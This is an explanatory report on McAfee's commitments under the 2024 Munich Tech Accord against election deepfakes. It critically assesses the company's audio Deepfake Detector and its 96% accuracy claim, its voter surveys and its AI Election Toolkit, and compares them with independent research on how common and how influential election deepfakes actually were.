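# McAfee and the 2024 Munich Tech Accord on Election Deepfakes

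## What did McAfee promise when it signed the accord?

McAfee is an American company that sells security software to consumers, mainly protection against viruses, online scams and identity theft. An investor group led by the private equity firms Advent International and Permira bought it on 1 March 2022, in a deal that Permira (2022) valued at more than $14 billion.

On 16 February 2024, McAfee and 19 other technology companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (the Tech Accord, 2024). They announced it at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of heads of state, diplomats, and military and intelligence officials. The companies wanted to keep AI fakes from deceiving voters in a year when more than four billion people in over 40 countries would choose their leaders. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with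 AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) describes two of the recent cases that had alarmed the companies: robocalls imitating President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's January primary, and fake recordings of a Slovak candidate discussing rigging an election and raising the price of beer.

Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024) lists all 20 of the first signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, X, the chip designer Arm, and two security companies, McAfee and Trend Micro. Seven more joined later: Gen (the owner of Norton antivirus), GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. The Munich Security Conference, which convenes the group, lists all 27.

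### The terms

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Making one costs little. Staff at a Microsoft lab spent less than $20 on computing time to produce realistic videos of a company executive giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, languages of which the executive knows only a few words.

A cheapfake is a cruder manipulation that needs no AI. Trend Micro's *What is a Deepfake?* gives spliced film, slowed-down speech and hired lookalikes as examples. McAfee also uses the word for genuine video with fake audio spliced in. In remarks presenting its audio detection technology, published by the trade site The Fast Mode, the company described "cheapfake" scams in which a celebrity's cloned voice announces a giveaway. The signatories would not have called these cheapfakes, because voice cloning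 uses AI.

The signatories' own term was "Deceptive AI Election Content", which means convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other important figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. The definition leaves out written text, so it covers a robocall in a synthetic voice that gives the wrong polling day but not a text message with the same lie, even if a chatbot wrote it. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, criticised this gap because chatbots had already helped people spread election misinformation. The signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can do similar harm but made no commitment about them.

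### The eight commitments

The accord has seven goals, which McAfee calls principles: prevention, provenance (recording where content comes from), detection, quick response to incidents, joint evaluation, public awareness, and resilience. The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024" to pursue these goals.

| No. | The commitment in plain words | Wording that sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
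| 1 | Develop and use technology that reduces the risk, such as detection tools, watermarks and records of origin | "supporting the development", "continuing to invest", "working toward" |
| 2 | Examine their own AI models for ways in which people could misuse them to deceive voters | "assessing models in scope" |
| 3 | Look for deceptive AI election content on their own platforms | "seeking to detect" |
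| 4 | Deal with the content they find there | "seeking to appropriately address" |
| 5 | Help other companies by sharing good practice, tools and warning signals | "sharing best practices", "exploring pathways to share" |
| 6 | Tell the public how they handle such content | "providing transparency" |
| 7 | Keep in touch with civil society groups, academics and other experts | "continuing to engage" |
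| 8 | Help the public to recognise such content and resist it | "supporting efforts to foster" |

Some of these verbs commit a company to more than others. A company can plainly fail to share best practices or provide transparency, but it is much harder to fail at "seeking to detect", because even a careless search that finds nothing counts as seeking. A company that already talks to academics can satisfy "continuing to engage" without changing anything. The first commitment opens with the document's strongest verbs, "developing and implementing", but the three clauses beneath it commit companies only to supporting, investing and working toward labels "as appropriate".

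The Brennan Center made a similar distinction a year later, when it assessed the signatories. Its appendix *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) treated phrases such as "by sharing best practices" as binding and phrases such as "this might include" or "for instance" as non-binding, and held companies more strictly to the first. On that reading, most of the concrete measures in the accord are optional, because reporting buttons for users, published policies, education campaigns and open-source tools all appear as examples.

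Accounts at the time disagreed on whether the companies had promised to remove deepfakes. The Brennan Center described commitments to flag deepfakes and remove deceptive content when needed. O'Brien and Swenson, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes. The accord's wording is closer to the AP's account. It uses the phrase "appropriately address", and its examples are published policies and contextual information, with no mention of removal.

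The companies signed a "voluntary framework" that is not legally binding and has no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. The Brennan Center pointed out in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that the accord has no mandatory reporting, no agreed metrics and no way for outsiders to audit what companies claim. The transparency commitment comes closest to a reporting duty, but it sets no date, format or minimum content. O'Brien and Swenson thought this vagueness had probably helped to win over such a varied group of companies.

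McAfee's promise to take the eight steps ran to the end of 2024. In June 2026, two dozen civil society organisations used Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) to ask companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the steps for future elections.

### Which commitments could a security company meet?

The accord covers deceptive content that people create with a signatory's large public platforms or openly released AI models, or distribute on a signatory's large social or publishing platforms. Microsoft likewise described it as a pact between companies whose AI services can create deepfakes and companies whose consumer services can spread them. McAfee, which sells software to people who may encounter deepfakes, belongs to neither group.

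The organisers qualified the commitments in their launch announcement, which says that they apply "where they are relevant for services each company provides" (Munich Security Conference, 2024). The accord does not list which commitments are relevant to which company, so readers have to infer McAfee's from the wording.

Three of the eight commitments do not apply to McAfee. Its business does not include generating images, video or voices for the public, so it has no relevant model to assess under no. 2. Nos. 3 and 4 concern detecting and acting on deceptive content "hosted on our online distribution platforms", and McAfee does not run a social or publishing platform.

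Commitment no. 1, on technology, applies only partly to McAfee. The company has no generator whose output it could label, but the text names "developing classifiers" as one way to comply. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes such as genuine and AI-generated, and it is the core of a deepfake detector. McAfee's technology fits the clause only loosely, because it analyses sound and the clause concerns identifying AI-generated images.

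A company can meet the remaining four commitments without having a model or a platform. McAfee could pass on what it learns about a circulating fake to the platforms that host it (no. 5), tell the public what it is doing (no. 6) and consult outside experts (no. 7). Public awareness (no. 8) suits McAfee best. The examples there include education campaigns and tools that give users "useful context" about what they see online, and a browser warning fits that description.

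The Brennan Center (2025) sorted the commitments differently in its company evaluations. It marked commitments 1, 2, 4 and 6 as not applicable to McAfee and counted the company's detector under commitment 3. This is hard to reconcile with the accord's text, in which commitment 3 concerns a signatory's own platforms and commitments 1 and 8 could cover detection tools.

Later events point to the same mismatch. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to the signatories in May 2024 to ask what they were doing. He wrote again before the 2026 midterm elections. *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), from his office, lists 17 recipients of that second letter. All are AI developers, makers of editing software or platforms, and McAfee is not among them.

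### McAfee's pledge of February 2024

McAfee (2024) explained its decision to sign in a blog post on 23 February, a week after the accord's launch. It wrote that it had pledged to help prevent deceptive AI content from interfering with the year's elections, and it restated the accord's definition of such content almost word for word. It singled out three of the accord's seven principles (detection, public awareness and resilience) and said it had played "a strong role" in these even before joining. The post did not go through the accord's eight commitments.

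The selection of principles made McAfee look like a more natural signatory than the commitments do. The detection principle calls for attempting to detect deceptive content without restricting where that content appears, while the corresponding commitment covers only content on a signatory's own platform.

McAfee then listed its work to date, starting with Project Mockingbird, a technology it had announced in January for detecting AI-cloned voices in messages and videos. It also listed its blogs, research reports and guides, and a feature that warns users about suspicious links in texts, emails and social media. McAfee connected this feature to elections through phishing sites with political themes. The accord defines the content it covers as audio, video and images, so the link warnings, which guard against fraud, fall outside that definition. The signatories separately called it essential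 to keep investing against cyber threats to elections, which is the closest the text comes to covering the feature.

According to McAfee, all of this predated the accord, which "only bolsters our efforts by aligning them with others". Bond (2024) similarly observed in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, that the agreement as a whole largely outlined initiatives that were already under way.

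McAfee made one specific statement about the future in the post, which was that readers could expect "similar detection technologies" for all kinds of content, including video, photos and text. It gave no date and did not say that these would arrive before any election. The statement goes further than the accord, which leaves text out, and an outsider can check whether McAfee followed through. The closing promise to contribute "everything we can bring to bear" is too general to check.

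McAfee also called for laws to curb harmful uses of AI and penalise the people behind them, arguing that fair elections depend on nations and the rule of law as well as on technology companies. As an example, it cited a recent ruling by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, that made AI-voiced robocalls illegal and gave state attorneys general new means to pursue the callers. O'Brien and Swenson noted that the ruling did not cover audio deepfakes on social media or in campaign advertisements.

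### McAfee's statement of September 2024

Seven months after the signing, the accord's website published statements from signatories about their work since February. McAfee's entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) is the fullest list of what the company itself presented as fulfilment. After some opening sentences on its long record in election security and AI research, it made these points:

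- In August it had launched McAfee Deepfake Detector, which works in the browser on certain AI PCs (computers with a chip that runs AI models on the machine itself) and alerts users when a video they are watching contains AI-generated audio.
- It had begun with audio because its threat research found that most deepfake videos relied mainly on AI-made or AI-altered sound to mislead viewers.
- It was committed to bringing the detector to more platforms and to extending it to other kinds of deepfake, such as images.
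- It was "exploring other avenues" for using its detection technology between the point where content is distributed and the point where people view it.
- It had opened the Smart AI Hub at mcafee.ai, a website with information and interactive material about deepfakes and AI-driven scams.
- It published blogs and social media posts about deceptive AI election content and how to recognise it, including articles on particular cases.
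- It regularly offered its expertise to news outlets.

McAfee described the detector, the website, the articles and the press work as done or under way. Wider availability, image detection and the new avenues were still intentions. Image detection had already been a plan in the February post. McAfee no longer mentioned that post's plan for text or presented the link-warning feature as election work.

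McAfee's statement is a self-report that nobody outside the company has checked, and it contains little that an outsider could check. McAfee gave no figures for users, alerts, readers or visitors, whereas Microsoft, in its entry in the same update, reported more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries with over 4,700 participants. Google arranged its entry by commitment number, but McAfee did not link its work to the eight commitments. Nearly all of that work would fall under public awareness (no. 8), and the detector would also count towards technology (no. 1). McAfee described no sharing of tools or signals with other companies (no. 5) and no contact with civil society groups or academics (no. 7), although it could have done both.

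McAfee's opinion surveys about deepfakes do not appear in the statement either. McAfee publicised them separately and quotes one, done in 2024 with the research firm MSI-ACI, on the detector's product page.

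## What could McAfee's deepfake detector do before the 2024 elections?

The Deepfake Detector was the most substantial item in McAfee's September 2024 statement. Between its launch on 21 August and the US election on 5 November, it could warn owners of certain new laptops that a video in their browser probably contained AI-generated speech in English. It could not check pictures, phone calls or speech in other languages, and it launched after the 2024 elections in India, the European Union and the United Kingdom. McAfee claimed it was 96% accurate but did not publish enough information to calculate how often its warnings would be right.

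### From Project Mockingbird to the Deepfake Detector

McAfee first showed its deepfake detector in January 2024 at the Consumer Electronics Show, a trade fair in Las Vegas, under the name Project Mockingbird. In its announcement, McAfee claimed 90% accuracy and described combining "contextual, behavioral, and categorical" models to determine whether the audio in a video is likely to be AI-generated. It did not explain what each kind of model detects in a recording.

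Elections were part of McAfee's pitch from the start. Steve Grobman, the company's chief technology officer, promised that people watching a video about a presidential candidate would know "instantaneously" whether it was real or "AI-generated for malicious purposes". In the same announcement, he compared the technology to a weather forecast, in which a 70% chance of rain helps people plan their day. The forecast is the better description, because a detector of this kind estimates how likely it is that a machine produced the sound and cannot determine anyone's purpose.

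McAfee was still developing and testing the technology at that point. *McAfee takes on deep fake audio at CES 2024* (Gupta, 2024) reports that the company planned to include it in McAfee+, its subscription package, at no additional cost. Existing customers would have received it on the computers they already owned.

In May, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, McAfee (2024) presented the technology with the chipmaker Intel under its new name, McAfee Deepfake Detector. McAfee described the models as transformer-based neural networks, a type also used in chatbots, trained to recognise AI-generated sound. The models now ran on the neural processing unit (NPU) of an Intel chip, and McAfee measured a performance gain of up to 300% over running the same model without the NPU, a figure that describes the model's speed and not its accuracy.

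The finished product went on sale on 21 August, only on Lenovo laptops. In the launch announcement, McAfee said the detector was 96% accurate and had been trained on close to 200,000 samples.

### How it worked

Once a user opted in, the detector checked any audio playing through the browser, as McAfee (2024) explained in a post for voters. The user could switch it off at any time. The analysis ran entirely on the laptop's NPU, so no recording had to go to McAfee's servers. If the detector found AI-generated sound, it warned the user within seconds and left them to decide what to do. Axios' *New McAfee tool can detect AI-generated audio* (2024) describes the warning as a red icon that users could click for more detail. On its undated product page, McAfee adds that the detector shows which parts of the audio it has flagged.

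The automatic check was the design's main strength. Most deepfake detection services require someone to upload a file, which people do only when they already suspect a fake. A convincing fake of a candidate raises no suspicion, so a tool that checks every video automatically can help with fakes that no one would think to upload.

Even on a suitable laptop, the detector did not work on copy-protected video, although this mattered little because such video mostly comes from film studios and other large companies. Silent viewing was a bigger gap. *McAfee Rolls Out Deepfake Detector in Lenovo's New Copilot-Plus PCs* (2024), a blog's repost of what appears to be a CNET article, reports that the detector did not help people who scrolled through their feeds with the sound off, and that it could not assess photos.

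A detector that checks only sound, however accurate, also misses deepfakes in which the voice is genuine. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites the comedian Jordan Peele's imitation of Barack Obama, which combines Peele's real voice with AI-altered video.

### What 96% accuracy leaves open

McAfee disclosed the general type of model, the approximate number of training samples and a single accuracy figure. It did not say what recordings it tested the detector on, what share of them were fake, or which voice generators produced the fakes. It gave no false alarm rate and did not say whether the 96% referred to short audio clips or whole videos. It also did not say whether it used the same test in January and August, so the rise from 90% to 96% could reflect a better detector or an easier test.

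Accuracy is the share of all items that a detector sorts correctly, and it depends heavily on the mix of fake and genuine items. If 1% of videos contain AI-generated audio, a program that never issues a warning is 99% accurate but detects none of the fakes. To judge a detector, a user needs to know its detection rate (the share of fakes that it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of genuine items that it flags).

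Suppose McAfee's 96% figure applies equally to videos with AI audio and genuine videos, so that the detector flags 96% of the former and wrongly flags 4% of the latter. If someone watches 1,000 videos and 10 contain AI audio, the detector flags about 10 of those (9.6 on average) and about 40 of the 990 genuine ones. The viewer sees about 50 warnings, and roughly one in five is right.

| Videos with AI audio, out of 1,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
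|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 40 | about 20% |
| 100 | 96 | 36 | about 73% |
| 500 | 480 | 20 | 96% |

The detector is the same in every row, and only the proportion of fakes changes. Warnings are correct 96% of the time only when half of all videos are fake. A developer might well choose that mix for a test set, but few people encounter it while browsing. With 10 fakes in 1,000 videos and the same detection rate, McAfee would have had to cut the false alarm rate to about 1% for even half of the warnings to be correct.

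The true rates may have been better or worse than this. Developers can usually set a detector to warn less readily, which reduces false alarms but misses more fakes, and McAfee did not disclose its threshold. False alarms are a particular problem for voters, because a warning on a genuine recording may persuade them that a candidate's real words were fabricated.

A correct warning does not prove deception either. According to Security Boulevard's *McAfee Unveils Tool to Identify Potential Deep Fakes* (2024), Grobman acknowledged at the launch that not every AI-made recording is malicious. Synthetic narration, dubbing and open parody can contain AI audio. The Tech Accord concerns only content that deceives voters, so the share of warnings that pointed to such content must have been lower than the table suggests.

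### Who could use it before polling day?

The detector went on sale 76 days before the US election. India had finished voting on 1 June, the European Union on 9 June and the United Kingdom on 4 July.

McAfee's announcements are inconsistent about when sales began outside the United States. The first version of its blog post, issued on 20 August, said the product would start in the US and reach the UK and Australia "later this year" (McAfee, 2024). The launch announcement gave 21 August for all three countries, and so does *Introducing World’s First Automatic and AI-powered Deepfake Detector*, a later version of the blog post. ChannelLife Australia's *McAfee launches Australia’s first AI Deepfake Detector on Lenovo* (2024) reported on 28 August that Australians could already buy it, so sales there had probably begun in August. McAfee is the only source for the UK date, as TechInformed covered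 the launch for British readers without giving one. British voters had gone to the polls seven weeks before 21 August.

McAfee made two other changes to the blog post. It narrowed the offer from "all new Lenovo AI PCs" to "select new Lenovo AI PCs". In the first version, a McAfee executive also asked whether "Trump or Harris" had really said something, and in the later one the executive asks about "a politician".

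Lenovo's exclusive period ran to mid-September, which gave other manufacturers about seven weeks to follow before the US vote. In the week after the launch, McAfee had no further partners to announce, according to Laptop Mag's *This one McAfee feature makes the Lenovo Yoga Slim 7x the only*. In a post dated 25 September, McAfee (2024) lists models from Lenovo, Dell, Acer, HP, ASUS and Samsung. McAfee edited that post in late November, so it does not prove that all of these machines came with the detector before polling day.

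Neither McAfee nor Lenovo appears to have published sales figures for PCs with the detector, so the number of people who had one is unknown. McAfee's September post quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner of 114 million AI PCs in 2025, an increase of 165.5% on 2024. That implies about 43 million from all manufacturers worldwide in the whole of 2024. Even if all of them had carried the detector, there would have been about one for every hundred of the more than four billion people whose countries held elections that year. The real number was certainly far smaller, because the detector was available only on certain models sold in a few countries, and only to buyers who opted in. The free trial lasted 30 days, so anyone who started it in August had to pay to keep the detector until the election.

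Everyone else could submit a suspicious video by hand through McAfee's Smart AI Hub. Far more people could use this option, but it lacked the detector's main advantage because someone had to suspect the video first.

### Would it have caught the Biden robocall?

The fake calls in President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's January primary were among the cases that had alarmed the companies when they drew up the accord. McAfee's detector was seven months from release at the time of the calls. Even if it had been available, it would not have helped the people who received them, because it analyses sound that plays in a browser on a PC, and the calls came by telephone. It could at most have flagged a recording of a call that someone later played online.

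Fake recordings of a Slovak candidate circulated online, where a browser tool could in principle have checked them. But the recordings were in Slovak, and McAfee's detector worked only for English.

The detector's design suited a narrower kind of fake, a video with a cloned English-speaking voice that someone watches on a site such as YouTube or X, using a laptop with the sound on. Election deepfakes do spread this way, but the detector did not protect voters who saw the same video on a phone.

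### Image detection for Yahoo News

On 23 October, thirteen days before the US election, McAfee announced that Yahoo News had built McAfee's image detector into its system for checking content quality. The software flags images that may have been made or altered with AI, and Yahoo's editorial standards team then decides whether they meet the site's guidelines. The arrangement covers only images on Yahoo News in the United States.

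Flagging images for Yahoo's editors was probably the more effective use of the technology. Yahoo reported an audience of more than 190 million people a month, none of whom needed a new laptop or had to opt in. False alarms also do less harm because an editor checks each flagged image before readers see any warning. The arrangement fulfilled McAfee's stated plan to extend detection to images, at least for one customer.

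The benefit to voters is still hard to judge. Yahoo News takes much of its material from established publishers, which are less likely than anonymous social media accounts to publish deceptive fakes. McAfee gave no accuracy figure for the image detector, and neither company reported how many pictures the detector had flagged before the election.

### How detectors fare on real fakes

No independent test of the McAfee Deepfake Detector appears to exist. Laptop Mag recommended a Lenovo laptop because of the detector but didn't test its accuracy, and TechInformed attributed the 96% figure to the company. The closest available evidence is on how other detectors perform.

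The benchmark by Chandra and colleagues is especially relevant because it consists of material that people came across in 2024. Users of social media and of TrueMedia, a non-profit detection service that had also joined the Tech Accord, had flagged each item as possibly AI-made. The benchmark contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the items as real or fake by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation.

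The researchers then ran freely available detectors on the collection and compared the results with the scores the same detectors had achieved on older academic test sets. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUC fell by 48% for audio detectors, 50% for video detectors and 45% for image detectors, and many of them did little better than guessing.

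Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The researchers tested 22 models from seven companies, including Hive, Pindrop and Reality Defender but not McAfee. No model reached 90% accuracy, according to the summary of the results in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026). McAfee's claim of 96% is therefore higher than the accuracy of any commercial product in this test.

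The comparison has limits. Both the fakes and the genuine recordings in the benchmark were harder to judge than what people ordinarily see online, because people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. The audio labels, however, may make commercial detectors look more accurate than they are. When sources could not settle whether a voice was synthetic, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The results are a good reason not to assume that McAfee's figure held for the fakes voters encountered in 2024, though they do not refute it.

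Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detector company BitMind, published the kind of detail that McAfee withheld. On the video part of the same benchmark, their system had an AUC of 0.822, slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial detector in the original test. But with the false alarm rate held to 1%, it caught only 24% of the fakes. In the earlier example of 10 fakes among 1,000 videos, such a detector would give two or three correct warnings and about ten false alarms, so again only about one warning in five would be right. BitMind's system analyses pictures and McAfee's analyses sound, so these numbers do not carry over to McAfee's detector, but they show that a detector can have a respectable overall score and still miss most fakes when false alarms are kept low.

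Miyachi and Uys also argue that any detector starts to go out of date as soon as its developers stop training it, because new generators keep appearing. If they are right, an accuracy figure from August 2024 would have needed regular updates.

### The detector after 2024

McAfee (2025) did extend the detector to more machines, announcing in January 2025 that HP was preinstalling it on two of its OmniBook laptops in the US, the UK, Australia, India and Ireland. Indian buyers got it seven months after their general election, and it still worked only in English. McAfee now wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of training samples but gave no accuracy figure. On its undated product page, McAfee offers the detector on all PCs with Intel's Core Ultra 200V chips.

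McAfee's accuracy claim seems to have stayed at 96%. Dell's *McAfee Smart AI™でデジタルの世界を保護*, an undated Japanese sales page, repeats that figure, and McAfee does not appear to have published a newer one or the test behind the 96% claim.

Researchers have meanwhile worked on a detector that is less tied to particular laptops. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (Pascu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser plugin that detects fake audio on the user's own device and is intended for the general public, journalists and fact-checkers.

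McAfee has turned its attention to scams. The website menu on *Love, Actually?* (2026), a McAfee press release about romance fraud, lists Scam Detector but not Deepfake Detector, although it does not show whether Scam Detector has absorbed Deepfake Detector. Belfiore (October 2026) reported in *L'antivirus McAfee s'enrichit d'une IA qui se méfie des scams* that McAfee had revised its security package again, this time around AI that looks for scams in messages and e-mail.

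## What did McAfee's surveys and election guide tell voters?

Anyone with a browser could read McAfee's surveys and election guide, whereas few voters owned a laptop that could run the detector. In the surveys, McAfee told voters that deepfakes were common and were affecting how people voted. Other pollsters also found Americans worried about AI, but researchers who collected election deepfakes found a few hundred at most and little sign that they had changed any result. In the guide, McAfee taught useful habits for checking a claim and gave tips for spotting fakes, though it admitted the tips were becoming less useful.

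### The three surveys

McAfee published its first survey with the announcement of Project Mockingbird in January 2024. The polling company YouGov had questioned 1,157 US adults online on 21 and 22 December 2023 and weighted their answers to represent the adult population. McAfee reported that 84% were concerned about how deepfakes would be used in 2024, with 52% worried that they would influence elections and 57% worried about scams.

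For the second survey, the research firm MSI-ACI questioned at least 1,000 consumers in each of seven countries in January and February 2024. McAfee (2024) led its April press release with the finding that 23% of Americans had recently come across political content that they later discovered was a deepfake. In India, 22% reported the same and 75% had seen some kind of deepfake, according to Odisha TV's *1 in 4 Indians came across political content*. The Indian respondents answered before voting began in their general election.

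It is unclear whether the American figure of 23% describes all respondents. SecurityInfoWatch's *McAfee study reveals concerns about the impact of AI-generated deepfakes* gives a fuller list of results, which includes a second 23%, for people who came across a faked political candidate and at first thought the material was real. This second figure covers only respondents who had encountered or fallen for a deepfake scam. The two figures may match by coincidence, or McAfee may have left the narrower base out of its headline. If it did, the share of all respondents would be only about 6% to 8%, because 26% had encountered such a scam and 9% had been victims of one. McAfee does not appear to have published the questionnaire, which would settle the question.

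McAfee published its third set of figures on 28 October, eight days before the US election. It wrote that 63% of Americans had seen a deepfake in the past 60 days, and that 48% of those who had seen one said it had influenced who they would vote for. It gave no sample size, dates, pollster or question wording. The words "Our own research reveals" link to the election guide, which does not contain these figures and instead quotes the 23% from the spring. McAfee was more open about a shopping survey the following month. BetaNews' *McAfee reports rise in AI scams and deepfake threats for holiday shoppers* gives that survey's sample as 7,128 adults in seven countries.

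| | December 2023 | January–February 2024 | Autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster | YouGov | MSI-ACI | Not published |
| Sample | 1,157 US adults | At least 1,000 people in each of seven countries | Not published |
| Americans who said they had seen deepfakes | 16% had seen or experienced a deepfake scam | 23% had recently seen a political deepfake and later learned it was fake | 63% had seen a deepfake in the past 60 days |
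| Americans who were concerned | 52%, about influence on elections | 43%, about influence on elections | 91%, about AI disinformation interfering with the election or with views of the candidates |

The spring figure of 23% covers only political deepfakes that people later found out about, while the autumn figure of 63%, as McAfee worded it, covers any deepfake. The rise therefore does not show that exposure almost tripled.

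### Did deepfakes influence 30% of voters?

McAfee's post and the press differ on what the autumn survey measured. McAfee wrote that people had seen "a deepfake", which could include a celebrity scam or a joke, while Fox Business' *Nearly 50% of voters said deepfakes had some influence on election decision* refers to "a political deepfake". The press version may be closer to the original question, because asking about influence on a vote makes more sense after asking about political material.

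About 30% of all respondents (48% of 63%) reported an influence on their vote. Fox Business reports "some influence", a qualification missing from McAfee's post, so these respondents did not necessarily change their minds. Someone who already disliked a candidate and felt a little surer after watching a mocking video could truthfully answer yes, and so could someone who recognised a fake and resented the side that had spread it.

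People are also poor judges of what influences their vote. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. These experiments tested ordinary campaigning, so they do not rule out a larger effect from a convincing fake, but they make it unlikely that deepfakes changed close to 30% of votes.

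The exposure figure has a different weakness. In the spring survey, 72% of American social media users said they found it difficult to spot AI-generated content. McAfee concluded that the true number of people exposed to deepfakes was probably "much higher" than the number who reported seeing one. But people who cannot tell real from fake both overlook deepfakes and mistake genuine clips, cheapfakes and ordinary photo edits for them. McAfee mentioned only the first mistake, and its survey cannot show which is more common.

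McAfee's head of threat research, Abhishek Karnik, told Fox Business that the problem was pronounced in battleground states such as Michigan, where nearly 71% reported seeing political deepfakes. The article's other state figures do not support a general pattern. Pennsylvania, at 61%, was slightly below the national figure, and Arizona and Georgia, at nearly half, were well below it. Unless McAfee polled each state separately, the state samples were also very small, since a national sample of 1,000 would include only about 30 people from Michigan.

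McAfee's findings on worry have better support. In Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024), 57% of 9,720 US adults were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false or misleading information about the candidates and campaigns. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, and it publishes its questions. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024), a smaller April poll of 1,020 adults, 78% expected AI abuses to affect the outcome of the presidential election, and 52% lacked confidence that they could detect faked audio. These polls measured Americans' fears, which are a poor guide to how many deepfakes there were.

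### How many election deepfakes did researchers find?

*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers 231 deepfakes related to the US presidential election that appeared on social media between May and December 2024. The researchers drew on an academic database, fact-checking organisations and news alerts, and screened 414 items by hand. Nearly two thirds of the 231 deepfakes (149) appeared on six days in mid-August, shortly before the Democratic convention.

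The researchers found no significant increase before Election Day. Their collection contains no deepfakes from the final week that targeted only Democratic or only Republican figures. In its October post, McAfee described "an explosive rise in malicious deepfakes in the run-up to Election Day", but the figures it cited as evidence all dated from June or earlier.

A few fakes can reach a very large audience. Postiglione and colleagues recorded 79.9 million views for the peak date, 21 July. Their collection also omits fakes that circulated in private groups or that no fact-checker noticed. The count of 231 therefore does not disprove the claim that 63% of Americans had seen a deepfake, but it is evidence against a large and growing number of fakes as the vote approached.

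The mix of formats matters for McAfee too. Of the 231 items, 169 were still images, which its audio detector could not check.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examines every case in a database of elections worldwide kept by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar material without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

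Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, which found that cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. By that count, most of the manipulated material fell outside the Tech Accord, whose signatories had made no commitment on cheapfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's database may have gaps, although another list of deepfakes from the 2024 elections had only 133 entries.

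*‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also reported that the expected surge of AI misinformation never came. False claims about vote counting and postal ballots spread widely, but mostly through text posts and video or images taken out of context. The Munich Security Conference, where the companies had announced the accord, likewise judged that AI disinformation had been less common and less influential than expected up to September 2024.

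### Could the harm lie elsewhere?

Counting deepfakes may miss the gradual damage they do. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, thought AI fakes had affected people's thinking, though he did not think they had changed the outcome of the US election. In Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, he described a general pollution of the information environment in which "people just started to give up". Zeve Sanderson of New York University added that researchers still lacked rigorous evidence of who had used generative AI at scale and why.

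Because deepfakes exist, politicians can also dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Tuquero gives examples from 2024. Donald Trump falsely said that a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, the lieutenant governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum.

This is a serious objection to concluding from the low counts that deepfakes did no harm. It does not support McAfee's figure of 48%, which was about votes. Awareness campaigns may do the same damage if they constantly warn people that nothing can be trusted.

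### The AI Election Toolkit and the Smart AI Hub

McAfee's main educational product for the US election was the AI Election Toolkit, a downloadable guide of about 27 pages. McAfee announced it in the same 28 October post, when people in some states were already voting.

In the guide, McAfee explains what deepfakes are and how they spread, then lists signs to look for. It advises readers to zoom in on photos and check hands, shadows and small details. In videos, the signs are odd blinking, speech that does not match the mouth, and speakers who barely move or never pass a hand across their face. In audio, they are a choppy rhythm, missing breaths and no background noise. McAfee also covers AI-written text, which the accord leaves out.

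McAfee acknowledged the limits of this advice, writing that blurriness, unnatural lighting and speech without breaths had once given deepfakes away, but "Increasingly, you can't count on those signs anymore." It kept the tips because some people still make fakes with older tools. Even so, on the next page it recommends listening for missing breaths and points out unnatural lighting in a fake photo of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. A voter could check a well-made fake for these flaws, find none and conclude that it is real.

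The guide's second method does not depend on visible flaws. McAfee asked readers to notice whether a post had provoked a strong emotion, to consider whether the claim was plausible, and then to follow a routine called SIFT:

- Stop before reacting or sharing.
- Investigate who posted the material.
- Find better coverage from a reliable source.
- Trace the material to its original context.

This routine works as well on cheapfakes and false text posts as on deepfakes, so it suited most of the misinformation voters saw in 2024. McAfee also listed five fact-checking services, including PolitiFact and Snopes, and referred readers to official sites and the League of Women Voters for information on polling places and registration. These referrals addressed false information about how to vote, the second kind of content in the accord's definition.

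The guide wrongly describes McAfee's Deepfake Detector as finding "AI-generated video", when the detector analysed only sound.

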